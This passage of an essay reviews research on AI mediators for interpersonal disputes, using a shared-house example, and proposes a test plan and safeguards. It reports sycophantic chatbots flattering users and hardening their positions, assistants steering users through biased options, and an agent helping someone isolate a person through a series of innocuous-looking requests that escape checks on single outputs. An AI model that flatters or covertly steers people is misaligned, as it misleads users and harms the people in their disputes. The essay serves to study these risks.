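The weights were also unstable, since the sellers' preferences before and after the dispute correlated at only 0.58. With four issues, swapping the first and second priorities, and also the third and fourth, gives a correlation of 0.6 between the old and new rankings. If the average seller made these swaps, the same full-refund deal would be worth 54.6 points to them instead of 45.4. This uncertainty affects every figure based on the weights, including each party's points, joint points and integrative potential.

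Perhaps the sellers had forgotten their first answers, or learned during the argument what they cared about, or came to value whatever they had managed to get. The later weights are the better standard if people learn what they want during mediation, but the earlier ones are better if people only talk themselves into accepting the result. Researchers could publish the results under both sets of weights and see whether the conclusions change.

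The AI buyer also behaved differently from most human buyers. About 18% of the disputes between two people in KODIS ended in an impasse, compared with 53% in this experiment, even though an impasse now paid nothing. The researchers used an AI buyer partly because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need a mediator. That makes the experiment more efficient, but its results may not apply to milder quarrels. The experiment also involved strangers communicating by text, and it had only two sides, so nobody could form an alliance against a third person, as Ana and Ben can against Chloe. Hale and Gratch call for tests against trained mediators before anyone uses such systems where the stakes are high.

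### Good messages and good outcomes

Asking readers which of two messages they prefer is much easier than running live disputes. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, about subjects such as barking dogs and undelivered parcels. People and GPT-4o each chose one to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Both then wrote a message to fit the kinds the human had chosen. Other evaluators compared the results without knowing who had produced them.

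The evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as better than or equal to the human's in 62% of cases. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, which is nearly even. The difference was larger for the messages, where they preferred the model's in 60% of disputes and rated the two equal in another 24%. They found the model's messages clearer, and the humans more often misunderstood the dispute or took sides.

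The human writers were the researchers themselves. None of the writers or evaluators had training in mediation or spoke English as a first language, so the experiment can't show how the model compares with professionals. The disputes were invented, so nobody replied to the messages.

In one example, party A asks B to delete a photograph of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human-written message tells B to delete the photograph because keeping it without consent is illegal. GPT-4o's message suggests that B post a different image that both find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is friendlier and more neutral. But that message never clearly asks B to take down the original photograph, and A might well have preferred the blunter human message. The legal claim may also be wrong in some countries, so a good mediator would probably check it and then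 ask B directly about removing the photograph.

People may also stop listening to a mediator whose messages read well. The University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering described an early example in October 2019. Kerstin Haring and other researchers gave three-person teams at a military academy a virtual assistant named Chris, an on-screen figure, and had them carry out a mission designed to fail, in 27 scenarios. Team members nodded and smiled at Chris and thanked it during the planning, but they paid less attention to it once the mission had failed and they were in conflict with each other.

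Chris was much more limited than today's language models, so we can infer little from its failure about how people would treat one of them. A team that has just failed might also ignore a human. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure attention to the mediator throughout a dispute, because people may like a mediator during the introductions but ignore it when they most need it.

### Following up real settlements

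Research on human mediators seldom measures lasting effects. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* combined earlier results and found small average benefits from mediation on every measure. It had 20 results on settlement rates and 10 on perceived fairness, but only 5 on whether people complied and one on long-term satisfaction.

The studies that do follow people for longer give reason to distrust early measures. Pruitt (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, analysed 73 community mediation sessions and interviewed the participants immediately afterwards and again four to eight months later. Neither how well an agreement solved the immediate problems nor how clear and feasible its terms were predicted long-term success. People did better later if they had worked on the problem together and felt that the procedure was fair.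 With only 73 sessions, the study could have missed a modest benefit from good terms, so it doesn't show that a mediator can neglect them. But a system that scores only the agreement, and not the process, may be measuring the less important of the two.

*Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, another study of 73 hearings, found that joint problem solving also helped in the short term. Hostility and prominent intangible issues made success less likely. Chloe's feeling that nobody asked her is an intangible issue, and a points system for hours and nights would leave it out.

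People's enthusiasm can fade as well. The Resolution Systems Institute summarises a study of mediation between parents in which 72% of those surveyed said that their communication had improved, while 54% of those interviewed weeks later said so. Some of the drop may reflect which parents gave interviews. Nearly all the parents (97%) said they would use mediation again, so asking about that would have shown almost nothing about how well it had worked.

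*Mediation in Small Claims Court* found that defendants who mediated were almost twice as likely to comply with their terms as those whose terms a court imposed. The researchers argue that differences between the defendants or cases can't explain this. People may feel more bound by terms they accepted themselves, which fits the professional codes' emphasis on free decisions. They may also agree only to payments they can afford.

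*Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* describes other findings, which conflict. One study found that people considered mediated outcomes fairer than trial outcomes, and another found no difference in how satisfied people were with them. In a third study, only the plaintiffs were more satisfied with mediated outcomes. An average over both sides would have hidden that difference, much as a joint points total can hide one side's loss.

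The best model for a long follow-up is a field experiment with separating parents in Virginia. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports on families in custody disputes whom researchers had randomly assigned to mediation or litigation. Twelve years later, parents who didn't live with their children had more contact with them and more say in their upbringing if they had mediated. This involvement had not led to more conflict between the parents. Random assignment makes the result much more convincing than a comparison of people who chose mediation with people who chose court. But the project had only 71 families and used human mediators.

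AI mediators have no comparable evidence yet. According to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, pilot programmes with the AI mediation platform Dyspute.ai were only beginning to produce data from real cases. The company hopes to eventually show courts and government agencies that its platform works at least as well as a human mediator. To show this, it will need to know what happens to similar disputes without the platform.

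### A test plan for a new system

A developer who wants to test a mediator for shared houses could start with simulated housemates to find obvious faults, and then recruit households with a current dispute about guests, noise or chores. Before the trial, someone independent should ask each person privately whether they feel safe, and refer anyone who doesn't to other help.

The trial should randomly assign houses to the AI mediator, a trained human mediator, or a waiting list with no mediator for the first three months. A fourth group could get the same private questions and a written template for an agreement, but no AI messages. If that group does as well as the first, the benefit probably comes from the questions, and a form would be cheaper. Participants should know whether their mediator is an AI or a human, because people in a real dispute are entitled to know.

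The analysis should compare houses by the group they were assigned to, even if the mediator never spoke or somebody left halfway through. Mediators tend to step in when a dispute is going badly, so comparing disputes in which they spoke with disputes in which they didn't can make a helpful mediator look harmful. In the 98 disputes with novice human mediators, Hale and colleagues found that people felt somewhat worse on three of the four parts of the questionnaire when the mediator had intervened, though the difference wasn't significant.

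**Outcomes for each person.** Each housemate would privately rate life with the quarrel and the main proposals from 0 to 100, twice before the mediation, two days apart. The difference between the two sets of ratings shows how much they change without any negotiation. The mediator shouldn't see any of the ratings, since it won't have them in ordinary use.

If the housemates sign C (guests until 10 pm on three nights), the result for their house might look like this:

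| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mediation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Expected under C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 180 |
| Three months later | 68 | 61 | 38 | 167 |

The total has risen by 47 points, so the house would count as a success on joint points. But Chloe is 2 points worse off than during the quarrel and 12 below what she had expected. The 2-point drop may be noise, but an interviewer should still ask her what happened. Perhaps the guests leave at ten, but Ana then washes up until midnight.

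Across many houses, the main result could be the share of houses in which at least one person is clearly worse off than before, compared with the same share among houses on the waiting list. If the AI mediator lowered this share from 20% to 10%, the trial would need about 200 houses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should publish this choice before the trial starts. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and advertise only the one that improved. Secondary results would include the smallest gain in each house, averaged across houses, as well as the impasse rate, perceived fairness, and how accurately each person can name the others' priorities.

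An interviewer should follow up with each person separately after one month, three months and a year, including people in houses that reached no agreement. The questions should cover behaviour as well as feelings, for example how often guests stayed past the agreed time last week, whether anyone has stopped using the living room, and whether the housemates now settle new disagreements by themselves. The waiting-list houses get their mediator after three months, so only the other groups can be compared at one year.

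People who move out are the easiest to lose from the trial and may be the ones the mediation harmed, so the interviewer should make an effort to reach them. If Chloe has left and nobody asks her why, the remaining two may report that they are very happy in the house. The interviewer also shouldn't work for the developer, and the mediator shouldn't collect the ratings, because Chloe may be as polite to it as she was to Ana.

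## What users fear about an assistant in their social affairs

A trial like that can start only if everyone in a house is willing to accept the mediator, and people have many reasons to hesitate. Researchers know about these reasons mostly from interviews with a few dozen volunteers or fewer, often about systems that nobody has built. Designers can learn from such interviews about worries they would have missed, but not how common a worry is or whether it would come true.

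### Taking sides

For *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (2020), Luria, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 54 people from 18 families about a talking assistant that could use the whole household's data. They read out short cartoon stories and asked what the assistant should do if, for example, two relatives gave it contradictory orders. Some people thought it should never take sides. Most recognised that neutrality would be difficult once an assistant dealt with personal matters.

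The families often ended up discussing who owned the assistant. One child said that your own agent should be loyal to you, but couldn't say whom an agent that belonged to the whole family should be loyal to. One parent doubted that an assistant could be accountable to both sides of a conflict, and wanted it to be accountable to him. These families were imagining future assistants, since home assistants then mostly set timers and played music.

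Students who tried a working mediator were more positive about its neutrality. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot named Spritz with 12 students in four teams. Each team had 15 minutes to divide 10 points among fixing a product, improving the business pitch and researching users. The researchers gave each member a different division to argue for, so that every team would disagree. A language model scored recent messages for tension from using the same word differently and for tension from wanting different things. If either score reached 0.7 out of 1, Spritz paused the discussion, asked each member privately for their reasons, and posted an anonymous summary. This happened about twice per session.

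The students described Spritz as a secretary, a listener or a mediator, and liked that it didn't argue for anyone's position. Several said they would like a future version to advise the team, translate between fields or challenge the group's assumptions. They doubted that it would stay neutral in those roles, though Spritz had not performed them. If the students are right, the housemates' mediator would also struggle to stay neutral, because proposing C (guests until 10 pm on three nights) is already advice.

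People also see ordinary chatbots as neutral. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. Most considered it more objective than their friends and family. One woman wanted an outside view because her female friends would "almost always take your side."

The best experimental evidence suggests that this trust is often misplaced. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and others (a different team from the one behind Spritz) studied 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. In the experiments, sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing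 to repair the relationship. Training can cause sycophancy because developers reward models for replies that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right.

The people Wan and Hwang interviewed had each described the conflict from one side and heard one answer, so they had little way to tell whether that answer was neutral or flattering. The advice may still have been good.

Removing the flattery would solve only part of the problem. In the housemates' group chat, Ana said that guests had come twice last week and Chloe said four times. An honest chatbot that hears only Chloe's account will probably side with her because it has no reason to doubt the number, whereas a human friend might know Ana well enough to question it.

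A developer could test for flattery by giving the model the same facts about a dispute in two separate conversations, once as Ana and once as Chloe. The model may reasonably sympathise with each of them. But if it tells Ana that Chloe should give way on Thursday, and tells Chloe that Ana should, it is adjusting its verdict to suit whoever is asking.

### Making the quarrel worse

Suppose Ana and Chloe each spend an evening complaining to a chatbot. Afterwards, Ana is sure that she shouldn't accept less than 75 points, and Chloe that she shouldn't accept less than 48. Chloe now refuses A (guests every night), which would give her 20, and B (guests until 11 pm on four nights), which would give her 45. Ana refuses C, which would give her 70, and D (guests only when all three agree), which would give her 53. B, C and D are all still better for everyone than the quarrel, but no proposal is now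 acceptable to both women.

These thresholds are invented, though the *Science* study found a shift in the same direction. Someone less willing to repair a relationship may still repair it, so the study doesn't show how many quarrels flattery prolongs.

Giving each person a separate AI advocate may also make people more partisan. Zhang, Hou and Shao (2026) compared two ways of using AI in disagreements between couples. In one, a shared mediator summarised both partners' views. In the other, each partner had an AI proxy, and the two proxies talked to each other. OwnYourAI's *Two Bots, One Couple*, a summary of the study by a company that sells AI consulting, gives these average ratings:

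| | Shared mediator | One proxy each |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Sense of alliance | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Feeling bypassed | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Threat to the relationship's boundaries | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Motivation to repair | 5.1 | 4.2 |

One man said that he had been "rooting for my bot to win the point" against his partner, and that he finally had an ally who understood him. That may be pleasant, but it meant treating his partner as an opponent.

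The company's summary doesn't give the number of participants, and its headline claim that the mediator raised motivation to repair by 70% doesn't match the averages it reports, which differ by about 21%. The difference in alliance is more than twice the usual spread of the ratings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even in a small study. The difference in motivation is only about as large as the spread and needs more evidence. The proxies also helped some people by letting them watch the disagreement from outside, which made it less intense. One participant asked, "Do I really sound that rigid?"

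Even a shared mediator might harden people's positions in private conversations. One student said Spritz's private questions had challenged her and strengthened her arguments for the position the researchers had assigned her. This is good preparation for a debate, but in a dispute the mediator should also ask what would change her mind.

The opposite danger is that an assistant ends a quarrel before anyone has dealt with its cause. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports this worry. In the study, 12 people described the help they would like from AI in their online social lives. The researchers then turned these ideas and earlier research into 15 storyboards, and 18 people, including six of the original 12, discussed them. One woman feared that AI would advise her to step away from a stressful situation, and that she would lose a friendship she should have worked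 on. All 24 participants came from an online degree programme and wanted more social connections online, and most worked in technology, so other people might have different worries.

There is also evidence that AI can calm people. Wan and Hwang's interviewees said it had eased their anger and stopped conflicts from escalating. In the jersey experiment, negative emotion fell after the AI mediator's messages, although the emotion scores were unreliable. But a chatbot can also calm people by flattering them. Chloe might feel much better after an hour with a chatbot because it has convinced her that Ana is entirely to blame.

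### Exposing private matters

To ask for advice about Ana, Chloe has to tell the chatbot about Ana. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees felt safe with AI, especially because they thought it protected their privacy. The partners and friends they described had usually had no say in whether the AI was told about them. Wang and colleagues found that people felt differently when they imagined being the person discussed. One participant didn't want to go out with friends and wonder, "are they like having AI analyze me right now?"

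People don't always worry most about the most revealing data. The families in the home study strongly disliked the idea of an assistant that watched or listened, but were comfortable with one that used their emails, texts, search histories and locations. Luria and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how much technologies such as GPS tracking can reveal about them. The housemates might likewise object to a microphone in the living room but readily give the mediator two years of messages.

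Access can also tempt people who would rather not have it. Several parents said that reading their children's data would be invasive, but admitted they would probably do it if they could just ask the assistant. One teenager couldn't imagine their mother passing up the chance to look through a web history. Luria and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting access may be better than giving parents everything they want. For the same reason, a mediator shouldn't let Ana search old conversations for what Chloe said about her, even if Ana promises not to look.

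In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but involve other people. Some of these people also use the assistant, while others only appear in its data or receive its messages. An assistant can show one person's stored data to another user, infer sensitive facts about someone who isn't a user, or mistake a bystander's words for its owner's instructions. If Ben's friend calls out "tell Chloe we're staying till one", Ana's assistant might send the message in Ana's name.

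The review catalogues possible harms and can't show how often they happen. Chen and colleagues included a study only if it connected an assistant's operation to a risk, and they accepted anticipated consequences as well as observed ones. They read 237 papers from their database search in full and excluded 65 because the connection wasn't clear enough. They also found that the available and proposed remedies cover the risks unevenly.

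Some users may harm other people on purpose. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) describe in *Agentic Relationship Harm* how an AI agent could help someone keep up a false identity, make another person emotionally dependent, isolate that person, or prepare to take something from them. They argue that safety checks often judge single outputs, whereas this harm can develop over a series of tasks. If Ben wanted to isolate Chloe, he might ask for a warm message to her, a polite excuse to keep her friend away, and a list of the evenings when she is alone. Any one of these requests could have an innocent purpose.

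Some of Wang and colleagues' participants also feared that a permanent record of their social lives would make it harder to forgive others and to change. This conflicts with the case for recording who loses each dispute. The mediator could partly address both concerns by keeping the outcomes and deleting the conversations after a few months. Its records would then still show that Chloe had gained least in five of the last six disputes, but would no longer include what Ana called her in March.

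In a couple or a shared house, people can also disagree about how much privacy they need. *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (Naito, Bickmore and colleagues, October 2026) found this in a study of five couples. One participant was uncomfortable sharing anything about his personal life or emotions, while another thought companies already had so much of everyone's data that it hardly mattered. Some said they would be more comfortable if the data stayed on their phones and nobody used it for training. A conversation belongs to both people in it, so the more cautious one should decide whether a system may analyse it.

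### Speaking in someone's place

An agent that speaks for someone has to make even small social decisions. In the experiment for *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), each participant's AI agent joined a scripted group discussion with two simulated colleagues, Mary and Sam. Before the work updates, Mary asks how things are going outside work and whether anything fun or stressful is happening. An honest answer might reveal an illness or a break-up, but a vague one might seem cold. Later, Sam asks whether everyone is free for a workshop the next day, and the agent's answer could commit the participant's time.

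People can feel left out even if the agent represents them well. In the comparison of proxies with a shared mediator, half of the participants thought their proxies had voiced their views accurately, but many also felt bypassed. One described feeling like "a spectator to my own relationship." According to OwnYourAI, participants would accept delegation only for low-stakes practical matters, with both partners' consent and full transparency. Ana's and Ben's assistants could therefore agree on who buys the milk, but probably shouldn't negotiate over Chloe's sleep.

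An AI-written message can also make the recipient doubt the sender. Several of Wang and colleagues' participants said they would be less likely to reply to one because they wanted to see that the other person had put in time and thought. An AI-written apology might seem like an automated way to end an awkward conversation. Other participants thought people were gradually getting used to automated messages.

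Wan and Hwang cite an experiment that partly supports the worry. When AI wrote or changed people's messages, the senders seemed to be making less effort, which could lower satisfaction with the relationship. But they also found that people often saw it as caring when someone used AI to think about a problem and then wrote the message themselves. Chloe would probably do better to ask the assistant what she should find out from Ana than to ask for a finished message.

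The five couples made a similar distinction between helping a conversation and directing it. The researchers asked them about three possible tools, including one that suggests improvements to text messages and an earbud that prompts the wearer when their tone worsens. Each couple then designed its own tool. Many participants resisted advice from AI and preferred a mediator that would help them understand each other. One expected a model to call the couple rude because it wouldn't recognise their way of joking. Another feared that feedback would make her think about her performance instead of her partner.

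Three of the five designs would intervene during difficult conversations. One was a smart speaker that detects a row and sings playful lines to calm the couple, and another was a messaging app that offers both partners questions to consider. Naito and colleagues acknowledge that they probably recruited unusually happy couples, and that people may behave differently with a real system. They also excluded anyone with a mental health diagnosis or a history of domestic violence, but a singing speaker that might amuse a happy couple could humiliate or even endanger someone in an abusive relationship.

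### Losing skills and becoming dependent

Someone who always asks AI how to handle a confrontation may never learn to handle one. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study feared that people would become bodies "for the AI to live through." Others worried they would lose their individual ways of speaking, or wouldn't feel responsible for friendships an algorithm had helped them make. But two participants thought they could learn by watching the AI, as they would from another person.

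Wan and Hwang's interviews give some support to the hopeful view. Participants said AI had improved their empathy and communication skills, and Wan and Hwang suggest that people may need it less as they learn. Some participants also reported self-doubt or feared losing what made them unique. Many turned to AI only when they had no other way to solve a problem, so it had not yet replaced their friends.

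All of this comes from self-reports by people who had chosen to use AI. People may not notice that they have become dependent, or may feel more skilful without having improved. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with and without an assistant for some months, then compare how they handle a new disagreement without help.

Social pressure may matter as much as individual habit. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study expected to use AI because everyone else would, and feared being left out otherwise. In the shared house, once Ana's messages arrive calm and well organised, Chloe's may look unreasonable beside them, so Chloe gets an assistant too. Both then have to read what their assistants have sent to know what they have supposedly said. Another participant pointed out that in such exchanges neither person is sharing stories or growing closer to the other.

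### Steering that nobody notices

An assistant can influence a decision by choosing which options to show. Wang and colleagues' participants often wanted AI to suggest actions and wait for approval, but some realised that approval wouldn't protect them from a biased list. If the mediator offers the housemates only B and C, Chloe can choose freely between them and still get no more than 50 points. D would give her 53, but she can't ask for it if she hasn't thought of it.

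A summary can steer people in a similar way. When the students discussed Spritz, they raised concerns about the authority of AI-written summaries. A summary that describes the housemates' quarrel as a disagreement about hours leaves out Chloe's complaint that nobody asked her. Ana and Ben may then offer her an extra quiet evening and wonder why she is still angry.

The company that runs the assistant may have its own reasons to steer users. One of Wang and colleagues' participants argued that people would keep paying for an AI that approved of everything they did, and cancel one that held them to account. Others feared that companies would use their social data for advertising or collect more than they needed. These are suspicions about incentives, and the interviews contain no evidence that a company deliberately gave harmful advice. But a company could produce a flattering assistant without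 planning to, if it keeps whichever version of its model users rate most highly.

Luria and colleagues asked the families to set aside their concerns about service providers, so the families' ease with digital data shouldn't count as trust in a company. Some families still raised these concerns, and doubted that an assistant would stop collecting data when it was supposed to.

The couples' preference for subtle help makes steering harder to detect, and people can't question a nudge they don't notice. Some participants wanted a system that would improve their skills without announcing its purpose, and Naito and colleagues mention "mindless computing", a design approach meant to influence behaviour without demanding conscious attention. The mediator can be brief and still open, for instance by playing a short sound that everyone in the room hears and has agreed on beforehand.

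### Why people use it anyway

Some people find an assistant easier to approach than a friend. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees felt embarrassed asking people for help, as if he owed them a favour, and another liked that AI never became impatient with repeated questions. Others valued seeing a problem from angles they hadn't considered. Chloe might find it easier to admit to a chatbot that she is jealous of Ana's social life, and then decide whether to tell Ana.

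A machine may also be able to say things that would sound hostile from a housemate. One of Wang and colleagues' participants thought criticism would feel less confrontational from a computer, and some of Cheng and colleagues' students thought conceding a point would be easier if an AI asked for it. The students also found it useful when Spritz organised a confused discussion. But a message delivered more gently can be easier to dismiss, as the juniors in the Korean experiment found.

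Participants in these studies also wanted more ordinary help, with remembering the names of a friend's children, noticing when their voices had become harsh, and finding time to meet. All five couples included something playful in their designs. A mediator would need much less access to give some of this help than to analyse every argument.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

The table lists five common safeguards and the closest thing to a test of each in the studies discussed here.

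| Safeguard | Closest thing to a test |
|---|---|
| Consent of everyone affected | None; Naito and colleagues propose that both partners opt in |
| Equal access to the record | None; couples rated a shared mediator as fairer than separate proxies |
| Inferences that people can see and edit | Ten couples used such a system, ASIDE, without a control group |
| An off switch for any party | None; Naito and colleagues propose a way to pause sensing |
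| Disclosure of the operator's interest | None |

Chloe may agree to the mediator because she doesn't want to seem difficult, especially if her housemates Ana and Ben have already installed it. The system should ask each housemate privately and stay off unless all three accept. A trial could compare how many people refuse when asked privately and when asked in front of the others. Guests can't realistically sign a form each time they visit, so the mediator should leave out their names and not build profiles of them. If it needs more information about a guest, someone should ask that guest first.

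**Equal access.** Wang and colleagues' participants disagreed about how open a shared system should be. One wanted everyone to see what it was doing, while another preferred private conversations to avoid embarrassment. The housemates could all see when the mediator had spoken privately to someone and for how long, but not what they had discussed. They should also have access to the same quality of help. If Ana's subscription gives her a much better private adviser than Chloe can afford, the negotiation won't be equal even if both can see the same record.

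**Visible and editable inferences.** Letting users edit the mediator's guesses about them works best when those guesses annoy them. Chloe will probably correct a note that she is being stubborn, but she has little reason to correct one that she is being reasonable. Someone else has to check for flattery, and the test that describes a dispute from both sides would help. Bergen and Kraus have shown that instructions can make an AI interviewer affirm people less often. Researchers still need to test whether such instructions also make people more willing to repair their relationships.

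Wang and colleagues go further and suggest assistants that sometimes reply with a question or disagree. They warn that designers could become paternalistic, and say that users should consent to such challenges and be able to withdraw. For Chloe, a useful challenge might be "How would Ana describe last Tuesday?" A challenge like this would be much less useful to someone asking whether it is safe to go home.

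**An off switch.** Any housemate should be able to stop the mediator without giving a reason, but the switch can become a bargaining tool. Ana might use it whenever the conversation turns to Chloe's sleep. To discourage this, the housemates could agree that existing rules stay in force while the mediator is off and that nobody may keep using the transcript with a private adviser. They also need to decide what happens to stored data, because switching the mediator off doesn't delete what Chloe said yesterday. Letting each person delete their own private statements seems fair, but deleting a signed agreement should require everyone's consent.

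**Disclosure.** The operator should state who pays for the mediator, what it does with the conversations, and whether it earns more when people use the mediator longer. This matters particularly if the operator is someone outside the house. A landlord who offers a free mediator may want the three tenants to stay until the lease ends, even if Chloe would be happier elsewhere. The disclosure would give Chloe a reason to seek another opinion, but it wouldn't tell her which suggestions the landlord's interest had influenced. An independent tester could look for that influence by giving the mediator disputes in which moving out is clearly best for one person, and counting how often it mentions moving out.
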